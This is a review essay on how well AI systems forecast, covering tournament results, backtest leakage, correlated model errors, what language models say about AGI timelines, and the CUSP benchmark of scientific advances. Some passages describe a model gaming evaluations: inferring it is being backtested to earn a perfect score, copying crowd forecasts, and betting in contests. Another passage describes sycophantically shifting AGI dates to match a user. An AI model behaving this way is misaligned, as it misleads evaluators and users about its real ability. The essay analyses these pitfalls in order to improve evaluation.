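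ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that keeps adding new questions, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry in the benchmark, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, with several AI systems inside its confidence interval. But the comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered a different set of questions in 2024.

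### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the summer Cup, the first time one had won the contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places.

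Hundreds of entrants forecast questions that would be settled by September, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on the ship *MV Hondius*, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Liang's bot finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

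A single win is only moderate evidence of skill. Lu cites a calculation that, in a 50-question contest, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise still beats a perfect one 24% of the time. Luck matters even more when hundreds of people enter. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. But other results make luck a less likely explanation for AI's overall success. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest. In the 2025 contest that Metaculus ran with Astral Codex Ten, the best bot had already come 9th out of 2,975 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026).

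Profits on prediction markets, where people bet money on events, are harder to interpret. A developer of the forecasting system Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, but gains like this are more likely to be reported than losses. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that profit also depends on the timing and size of bets, not only on accuracy. They cite an experiment in which six frontier models traded with real money for 57 days, and each lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi.

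### How a test can flatter a model

Questions take months to resolve, so many researchers use backtests. They ask a model about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how often this fails.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2021 a forecasting site asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in April 2026. A researcher who runs a backtest in 2025 includes the question because she died in 2022, so the answer is known. But only a no could be known by 2025, since a yes was impossible before April 2026. A model that infers it is being backtested in 2025 can therefore answer 0% without knowing anything about her health. It would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecaster who said 30%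 would get 0.09.

The trick works in reverse for questions such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If that question has resolved by 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2036. Questions about AI milestones usually have this form, so a backtest on milestones AI has already reached would reward a model for always predicting fast progress. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which either answer could be confirmed by the test date.

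They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's study, and at least 10% in another data set, needed no forecasting for this reason. If a system scores 0.15 on the questions that need forecasting and 0 on the 10% that don't, its average is 0.135. That improvement is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 in Lu's test.

Questions written from news articles after the event are a worse test of forecasting, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself is a strong hint that one was found. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 model on multiple-choice questions from this data set and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

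Search is another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. A filter can remove such pages, but later events still affect how a search engine ranks old ones. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns articles on American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

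Knowledge cutoffs aren't entirely reliable either. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no known meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. After the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and place of the leaders' meeting that November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

These faults don't prove that any particular result is wrong. Lu collected the news for 130 questions on the day they opened, which rules out leakage through search. The models did about as well on those as on the 334 questions whose news Lu collected later.

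### Copying and gambling

Live tournaments avoid leakage because the outcomes aren't known when the models make their forecasts. But a model can still do well by copying human forecasts, for example by looking up the market price for the same event. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that frontier models of 2024 scored about 0.122 on ForecastBench when they were given the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it (lower is better). Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent this copying.

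A fairer test is whether a system beats the market price, but detecting a small advantage takes many forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about four times as many. The 99 questions in Metaculus's comparison are far too few to detect either.

Contests also reward gambling. Suppose two parties have an even chance of winning an election, and many other questions depend on the result. Two thirds of them will resolve as yes if the first party wins, and one third if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who assumes the first party will win says 67% on every question, and scores 0.22 if it wins and 0.33 if it loses. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.28, but if another gambler bets on the second party,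 one of the two will always beat the honest forecaster. With 173 bots in a tournament, some of the top ones probably rank highly because of such bets, whether or not their developers intended them.

Finally, the way researchers process forecasts can create a difference between models and people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched people, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. Before the researchers recalibrated the system's forecasts with Platt scaling, it had scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd, and they hadn't recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

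### Topic, news and wording

An average score can also hide large differences between topics. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested four models on 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 on each of six topics. Each model answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question opened. The table shows how often two of the models correctly answered yes or no.

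| Topic | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Politics | 64% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| Technology | 68% | 68% | 68% | 52% |
| Entertainment | 52% | 56% | 68% | 56% |
| Finance | 56% | 60% | 44% | 56% |
| Sports | 52% | 56% | 48% | 60% |

News improved forecasts about finance and sports but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts about technology and entertainment worse. In one case, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its answer after reading headlines that called an increase likely. In another, it mistook "MATS", an academic program, for the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the articles it had been given were about trucks.

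Each question is worth four percentage points, so most of these differences amount to only one to four questions. The high figures for geopolitics may also be weak evidence of skill if most of those questions had unsurprising answers.

The Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report look wrong. They give GPT-4.1 a score of 0.40 on the geopolitics questions, but it answered 22 of the 25 correctly. The worst score it could have earned is 0.34, which would require it to be barely above 50% confident on those 22 and completely certain on the three it missed. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a level of confidence, and they apparently scored the confidence as the probability of yes. A model that was rightly confident of a no would then get a very bad score.

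The wording of the prompt has a clearer effect. Lu also had the models write a fictional conversation, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. With the same news articles, o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 and GPT-4.1's from 0.154 to 0.184, which put GPT-4.1 ahead of o3.

### When stronger models do worse

Stronger models usually forecast better, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reports an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or collapse.

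They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model forecast a future number by giving five points on its probability distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, rather than answering yes or no. They scored the forecasts with CRPS, which is equivalent to adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so a forecast that is far too high scores worse than one that is slightly too high. The table shows the correlation between a model's rank in capability and its rank in accuracy. A negative number means that stronger models did worse.

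| What the models forecast | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, six quantities such as territory and treasury | Shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| The same game | Longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic, exponential growth then decline | Up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with the same kind of drop | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
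| House prices in 19 American cities from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles data | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

In the simulated series, the problem occurs when accelerating growth is followed by a break, and a drop alone doesn't cause it. Stronger models are better at recognizing exponential growth, so they raise the upper end of their forecast, which is then far too high when growth stops. The lower end hardly changes. The effect didn't appear for influenza, which has milder peaks than measles.

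Three of the real data sets are a somewhat unfair test because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the growth trend had broken. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season. In the real-world and simulated tests, the models were also given only unlabeled numbers and little time to reason. More reasoning may not help, though, since the correlation in the game was −0.56 among models that reasoned normally. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting reversed the effect, but naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation. In one test, Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize Brazilian prices, but then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

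On yes-or-no questions about the same game, stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. A question such as "Will the treasury be larger than it is now?" doesn't penalize a model for predicting that it will be a thousand times larger, so a benchmark of only yes-or-no questions would miss the problem.

Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so we can't tell from these results whether later models make the same mistake. The strongest models in the study were among the worst affected, though, and the effect showed no sign of fading. AI progress may have the structure that causes it. For example, a model that extrapolates METR's exponential trend could easily set the upper end of its 2030 forecast too high if growth slows before then. It might still do well on a yes-or-no question about whether the time horizon will pass a given length.

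### From next month to 2035

Success in forecasting tournaments is good evidence that a system can find relevant information and turn it into sensible probabilities. It is much weaker evidence that the system can predict whether AGI will arrive by 2035, partly because that forecast looks much further ahead. The questions in Lu's test resolved after 38 days on average, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. The end of 2035 is nine years away, more than 80 times Lu's average. Even the best human forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters were about as good at predicting events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead.

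Backtesting can't show how well language models forecast nine years ahead, because the test would need a capable model that knows nothing after 2017. Companies are training new models on text from ever closer to their release, which, as Paleka and colleagues point out, leaves a shorter and shorter period for testing the best ones.

The methods that win forecasting tournaments also have less evidence to draw on for AGI. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage is grounding almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies and detailed research. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. No comparable document exists for AGI, and there are no earlier AGIs from which to calculate a frequency. The standard Metaculus advice to favor the status quo works well for most questions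 about the next few months, but over nine years it could make a model too skeptical, especially since recent forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly too low.

Tournament organizers also write rules that usually settle the answer, but people still disagree about what counts as AGI. Many AGI forecasts depend on a condition, such as no government slowing AI down. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it, about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about the subject. The experts the blog spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

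FutureSearch's answer about colds shows that a system can easily produce a long-range forecast anyway. FutureSearch gave sensible reasons for its 7%, including the number of viruses involved and the time needed for drug trials and approval. It also said that halving colds by 2040 would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so the forecast depends partly on how likely such AI is by 2040. The tournaments provide almost no evidence of how well a system can judge that.

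## What do language models say when asked when AGI will arrive, and where does the answer come from?

Chatbots readily give a date for AGI, but the date depends heavily on the model and the wording of the question. Part of the answer comes from human forecasts that the model learned in training or found by searching. Asking more models adds less information than it seems to, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

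### Sixteen models in 2024

In July 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 leading language models for the probability of AGI by late 2030 (*AI Predicts AGI*, 2024). The best known were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old. The researchers told each model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to support its estimate with a mathematical model.

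The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%. Three models gave 38% or more, and none of the others went above 15%. The median was 12.25%, although the abstract lists it as 12.5%. The abstract also lists 47.6% as GPT-4o's answer, but in the tables that answer is from Perplexity's pplx-70b-online, and GPT-4o's is 45%. The tables are probably right, because the calculations in the appendix use their numbers.

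The prompt defined AGI as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can", but it counted AGI as having arrived if any one of three things happened:

- an AI wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, with no human editing;
- an AI works with cancer researchers who don't know that it is an AI, and discovers a new treatment;
- an AI runs a multinational company for a full financial year without human intervention and makes record profits.

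The first condition is much easier to achieve than AGI, since the prompt doesn't say how important the prize has to be. But an AGI that worked openly would fail the first two conditions, which both require people not to know they are dealing with an AI. A model could therefore give a high or a low probability for the same expected future, depending on whether it applied the definition or the conditions.

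The prompt also included the line "Here's a base rate for this event: 1%". A base rate is normally how often similar events have happened, but there were no past AGIs to count, and Davide and colleagues don't explain the figure. Nine of the 16 models described their calculation as a Bayesian update of that 1%. A Bayesian update multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't.

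A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 90 turns this into 90 to 99, or 47.62%, the figure the paper reports for pplx-70b-online. Two round guesses for the probability of the evidence, such as 90% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false, would give a ratio of 90, so the two decimal places probably don't reflect precise knowledge. The table shows how much the result depends on the base rate.

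| Likelihood ratio | Result from a 1% base rate | Result from a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 14 | 12% | 61% |
| 90 | 48% | 91% |

The middle row is close to the study's median. If the prompt had said 10% and the models had done the same arithmetic, the headline could have been that AI predicts AGI by 2030. Davide and colleagues never ran the prompt with a different base rate or with none, so it is unknown whether the models would have done the same arithmetic. The nine models that updated the 1% base rate had a median of 8%, and the other seven had a median of 12.5%. That fits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, but the groups are small and the models differ in many other ways.

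### The comparison with experts and the peer review

The models' forecast was more skeptical than that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The models gave a 12% chance of a journalism prize by late 2030. The researchers gave nearly 20% by then for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is much harder to achieve, since their curve reaches 20% in 2031. Davide and colleagues describe the models' 12% as surprisingly close to the researchers' 10%, but that 10% was for 2027.

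Davide and colleagues acknowledge that the models' answers shouldn't be compared directly with the researchers', since the two groups answered different questions. They still score each model by its closeness to the experts. But the scoring code in the appendix uses the 12% forecast from one of the models, Mistral-Large, as its target, so Mistral-Large ranks first.

Each model also graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, on nine criteria such as rich context, a thorough discussion of the base rate and a sufficiently complex statistical model. Davide and colleagues report a consistency of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and conclude that models can reliably assess each other's work. But the criteria cover how well a forecast is written and argued, not its accuracy, which nobody can know before the deadline. The models gave the best marks to pplx-70b-online, whose probability was the furthest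 from the experts'.

The 0.79 describes the average of 16 reviewers. For a single reviewer, the consistency was only 0.199. Averaging raises it to

(16 × 0.199) / (1 + 15 × 0.199) = 0.80

so a large enough panel looks consistent even if its members hardly agree. One reviewer, Qwen2, gave 14 of the 16 forecasts exactly the same average mark.

### Newer models

Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll · 50 models*, an informal poll the AI company ran in spring 2026, includes much newer models. Opper asked what year AGI would arrive, defining AGI as a system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, has professional knowledge across fields, and matches people at programming and at physical work with a robot body. The robotics requirement makes this definition harder to meet than most, and it was the main obstacle in many of the models' answers.

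The summary gives 2038 for AGI. The models' midpoints range from 2031 for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 2075 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 47 of 50 models that the summary reports as agreeing can't have agreed on the year. The table shows some of OpenAI's models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Midpoint for AGI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2075 | |
| GPT-4 | 2045 | 2040–2050 |
| GPT-4o | 2050 | 2045–2055 |
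| GPT-4.1 | 2042 | 2035–2050 |
| o3 | 2036 | 2028–2055 (90%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2033 | 2028–2042 (80%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2042 | 2035–2055 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2038 | 2032–2048 (80%) |

Newer models mostly give earlier dates, but the midpoints of the last three, which came out within a few months of each other, are up to nine years apart. If each 80% range leaves a 10% chance on either side, GPT-5.3 Codex gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, GPT-5.4 about 30% and GPT-5.2 more than 50%.

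Newer models may give earlier dates because they take recent progress into account, or because the human forecasts in their training text have moved earlier, as the Metaculus median did between 2023 and 2025.

### Borrowed forecasts

Models that search the web provide the clearest cases of borrowing. In the 50-model poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited Metaculus dates of November 2027 for weakly general AI and August 2033 for general AI. Its own midpoints were 2028 and 2033.

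Another Perplexity model gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, in an answer published by Opper. It derived this from a Metaculus-style median near 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029. But those figures were for a different event from the one it was asked about, which was AI that matches competent people at most useful cognitive tasks. The Metaculus test for general AI also involves assembling a model car.

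Models without search also cite human forecasts, sometimes incorrectly. Mistral Medium's answer gives 2047 as the median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but that date comes from the 2023 survey. The 2022 median was about 2060. Grok 4.1 Fast's answer gives the 2023 median as 2040 instead of 2047. It also uses Cotra's 2040 date for transformative AI to support its date for superintelligence, which would be much more advanced. In the 2024 study, seven of the 16 models referred to earlier predictions, such as Kurzweil's 2029.

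These citations don't prove that the surveys determined the dates. A model generates its reasons the same way it generates its date, so the reasons it gives may have had little influence on the date. For Sonar Pro, the link is convincing because the dates match closely. For a model without search, a researcher could change the survey date in the prompt and see whether the forecast changes with it.

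Some evidence that models inherit human opinion comes from other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' errors on Metaculus questions with those of human forecasters. Before ChatGPT, people's average error varied by topic much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the similarity disappeared in questions that resolved later.

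### Out-of-date beliefs

A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff, and some models also get the current year wrong. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, was choosing between ranges of years until AGI. It wrote that "we are currently in 2024", so 2030 was six years away and fell in the range of 5 to 10 years. In 2026, 2030 was four years away, so the wrong date changed which option its argument supported.

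The 50-model poll contains similar mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as current frontier models. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer puts weak AGI "within 6-8 years" with a midpoint of 2030, as if the present were between 2022 and 2024. These mistakes probably occur because people keep writing about a model for years after its release, so the training text contains far more about GPT-4 than about anything released just before the cutoff.

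The two kinds of staleness can shift a forecast in opposite directions. A model trained before the latest AI systems came out will probably predict AGI too late, since forecasters have often underestimated recent progress. But if it predicts a ten-year wait and counts from 2024 instead of 2026, it will give 2034 instead of 2036. Stating today's date in the prompt, as Davide and colleagues did, corrects the counting but doesn't add information about newer systems.

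### The options on offer

Opper's debates and polls also show the same model giving incompatible answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 settled on 2029 in one debate and on 2040 in *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models*. It voted for "after 2030" in *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models* and for 2029 to 2032 in *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models*. In *AI Roundtable Poll · 6 models*, it chose "within 50 years", and according to the summary, the whole group rejected a ten-year timeline as too aggressive.

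Models in three Opper debates defended quite different dates as the sensible middle. One argued that 2040 struck "the optimal balance", and the summary of another debate calls 2029 to 2032 the "Goldilocks" zone. In the third, DeepSeek V3.2 defended 2028 to 2035 as a balance between exponential progress and inevitable delays. Apparently the choice of options partly determines which dates a model treats as moderate, although this isn't a controlled experiment, because the questions offered different options and may have used different definitions of AGI. Similarly, changing only the form of the question doubled AI researchers' expected wait for HLMI.

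### Flattery, caution and chance

Three other influences are plausible, but the evidence about AGI dates is much weaker.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that confirm their views. A user who writes "isn't AGI mostly hype?" may therefore get a later date than one who writes "how soon will AGI change everything?" The Opper debates offer only indirect evidence of this, because the models were responding to each other rather than to a user. Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 2030 to 2029 after reading Grok's and Gemini's arguments, but in the debate where it chose 2040, it rejected their case for 2030. The one-year change might also have been a reasonable response to the arguments. To isolate sycophancy, a researcher would have to vary only the user's stated opinion, which isn't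 evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Developers also train models to hedge and avoid sensational claims, which could lead the models to give later AGI dates. Ten of the 16 models in the 2024 study emphasized uncertainty and possible obstacles. But cautious wording doesn't necessarily mean a low probability. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing the same model's AGI dates before and after this training would show whether the training affects them.

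Finally, the same model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Davide and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which means each model picked its next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it had calculated. A model that happens to begin with Bayes' rule instead of a growth curve may arrive at a very different number. The paper reports only one figure per model, so we can't tell how much of the spread from 3% to 47.6% is due to chance. The 50-model poll has four entries labelled Claude Opus 4, with midpoints of 2032, 2032, 2035 and 2037, but these may be different versions listed under a shortened name.

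### Why agreement among models adds little

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If the errors are correlated, the part they share remains. Suppose that *N* forecasts have errors of the same typical size and that the correlation between any two is ρ. Their average is then only as good as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. For 16 forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, this is 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.8), or about 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors in AGI dates yet. The table gives the effective number of forecasts for other values.

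| Correlation | 3 models | 16 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 other questions from Metaculus that had already resolved, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

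That conclusion is too strong, because he measured each error as the gap between the probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. All forecasters face the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their opinions have nothing in common. Suppose 30% of questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance from the outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and each forecaster's random choices add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, higher than Spiro's 0.77. His figure shows that averaging the three models removes little of their error, but part of that error is bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided.

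Other studies provide better evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happens more often when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when both are more accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many frontier models make highly correlated forecasts on Metaculus questions. xAI's Grok 4 improved combined forecasts disproportionately because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

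The same problem arises in epidemic forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines a COVID-19 project that combined forecasts from 28 models, none of them language models. The combination achieved a 34% improvement, compared with a theoretical 97% if the errors had been independent and unbiased. The 97% looks too high, because averaging 28 independent errors should shrink them by a factor of √28, or about 81%, but even by that measure the project missed much of the possible gain. The 28 models belonged to only a few families, within which the correlation was often above 0.95.

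The AGI answers in Opper's large poll look equally repetitive. GLM 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and one of the Claude Opus 4 entries come from four developers, but all give 2026 for weak AGI, 2032 for AGI and 2040 for superintelligence. GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also have the same 90% range for AGI, 2027 to 2045. Five other models, from four developers, give a range of 2035 to 2050. Independent analyses would be unlikely to match this often, although a preference for round numbers may explain some of the matches.

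Disagreement among forecasts doesn't prove that they're independent either. The 16 forecasts in the 2024 study varied widely, but all the models had received the same 1% base rate. If that rate pulled every forecast down, the average is too low no matter how much the forecasts differ.

### Doesn't a model read more than any person could?

The best argument for trusting a model's AGI date is that it draws on far more evidence than any human forecaster could read. A model with search can bring together chip production figures, benchmark results and surveys in several languages within minutes. This is an advantage when the relevant facts are public and current, are scattered across documents that each add something new, and largely settle the question. Many forecasting tournament questions are like this, which helps explain why AI systems now do so well on them.

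An AGI date meets these conditions only in part. There is much less evidence than the number of documents suggests, because a thousand articles that quote the 2047 median all draw on one survey. Several of the trend-based forecasts also rely on the same METR measurements. Some of the most informative evidence isn't public, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research. Reading more also doesn't settle whether skill at programming will carry over to management or medicine. Kokotajlo and Erdil have both studied the evidence for years, and their dates are still many years apart.

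The defence works better for the facts behind a forecast than for the date itself. A model can usefully report what each survey asked or how fast chip production is growing, and a reader can check these facts. Several models may cover more of the evidence if each has different material. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasters, reports that giving each model its own share of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same documents. All 16 models in the 2024 study received the same prompt, and Opper asked all 50 of its models the same question.

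A model that just repeats the Metaculus median may be giving a sensible answer, since that median could be the best forecast available. But a reader who cites the model and Metaculus as separate sources is counting the same forecast twice.

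## Can language models predict AI progress where the answer can be checked?

A language model can copy its AGI date from human forecasters, but it can't copy the result of an experiment that nobody had run when its training ended. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test models on such results. Models are fairly good at judging which technical change will work. They are bad at predicting whether or when a particular advance will appear, although the main test of this understates their ability.

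### Whether, how and when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. A language model turned each paper's summary into up to four kinds of question: whether somebody would achieve the result by a given date, which of four approaches would achieve it, in which month it would appear, and how the model being tested would solve the problem.

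Wu and colleagues tested six models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For advances made after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from a set of options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did much worse when it had to propose an approach itself, and an AI judge rated its proposals 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method that had worked. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49.1% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

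The yes-or-no questions are harder than they sound because the question-writing model made each "no" question by taking a real result and raising a number or adding a condition. For example, one paper reported a thin film that blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference. The "yes" question uses 70 decibels and the "no" question uses about 75, so to get both right a forecaster has to judge that the film reached the first figure but not the second. The checks compared each altered claim only with the original paper, so some "no" answers could be wrong because another team had done better.

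The results with a search engine suggest that these questions measure more than foresight. On a sample of 500 advances, GPT-5.4 could search the whole web, including pages that gave the answer. It picked the right approach 96% of the time but got only 60% of the yes-or-no questions right. In one case it found the right paper about metal catalysts but overlooked a condition about particle size that the question writer had added. When a model has found the answer and still gets the question wrong, either it has misread something or the answer key is wrong.

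On a sample of 100 AI advances, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same evidence. This shows that the questions can be answered with some success, but GPT-4o is an old model. Many of the advances had also been published before the participants answered. They were supposed to skip any they recognized, but they may have half remembered some results without realizing it.

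### Why the dates look late

On average, all six models predicted that advances would come later than they did. The mean error was 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues call this tendency "temporal conservatism" and warn that it could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

The finding may be very weak evidence about the models, because every advance in CUSP had already happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, only seven months earlier. Suppose that at the cutoff there are 1,000 possible advances, each with the same chance of arriving every month and a 50% chance of arriving within two years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a median of 24 months for each. About 180 of them arrive within the seven months, after 3.4 months on average, and only these get into the collection. The calibrated forecasts for these advances look 17 to 24 months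 too late, because the collection leaves out the other 820, which would have offset the errors.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with a rule that always gives the average publication date of the advances in the window. The rule scores 0.857, where 1 means the exact month, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.270. But nobody could have known that average beforehand, and the rule can hardly be more than four months off because the window is only seven months long. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 had the smallest average error, 4.9 months, because it dated many advances to around mid-2025 regardless of what they were.

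One sign of a real problem with dates is that GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its cutoff than on later ones, even though its training text could have covered the earlier ones. It apparently treated many things that had already happened as still to come. A fair test of whether models predict advances too late would set a list of possible advances beforehand and include the ones that don't happen in the results.

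### The AI advances alone

Wu and colleagues also break the results down by field. These figures combine advances from before and after each model's cutoff.

| | GPT-5.4, all fields | GPT-5.4, AI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all fields | Claude Sonnet 4.5, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right approach out of four | 82% | 82% | 72% | 77% |
| Whether it would happen | 50% | 46% | 51% | 60% |
| Date score (1 = exact month) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

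The clearest difference is in predicting dates. A forecaster who was always seven or eight months off would score 0.47, and one always 14 months off would score 0.24. Models may have more information about the pace of AI research. They may also predict earlier dates for AI results than for chemistry results, which improves their scores when every result in the collection came soon.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 60% of the questions about whether AI advances would happen. Always answering no would have scored about 64%, because that share of the AI questions are altered claims. The six models did best on questions about AI benchmarks, where they averaged 64%. CUSP contains equal numbers of true and altered claims about leaderboards. If those are the benchmark questions, always answering no would have scored only 50% on them, so the models' forecasts reflected some information about how fast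 scores rise.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

CUSP also includes a "Time Capsule" of questions that were still open in April 2026, which avoids the selection problem. Some are about the best score any AI will have reached on a benchmark by a future date. One benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects, where the record in April was 56.8% without tools such as web search and 64.7% with them. Another is GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions and where the record was 94.6%.

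| Model | Last Exam, no tools, October 2026 | Last Exam, no tools, October 2027 | Last Exam, tools, October 2026 | GPQA Diamond, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 74% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 62% | 69.5% | 96% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 62% | 65% | 71% | 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 68% | 70% | 75% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 68% | 95.2% |

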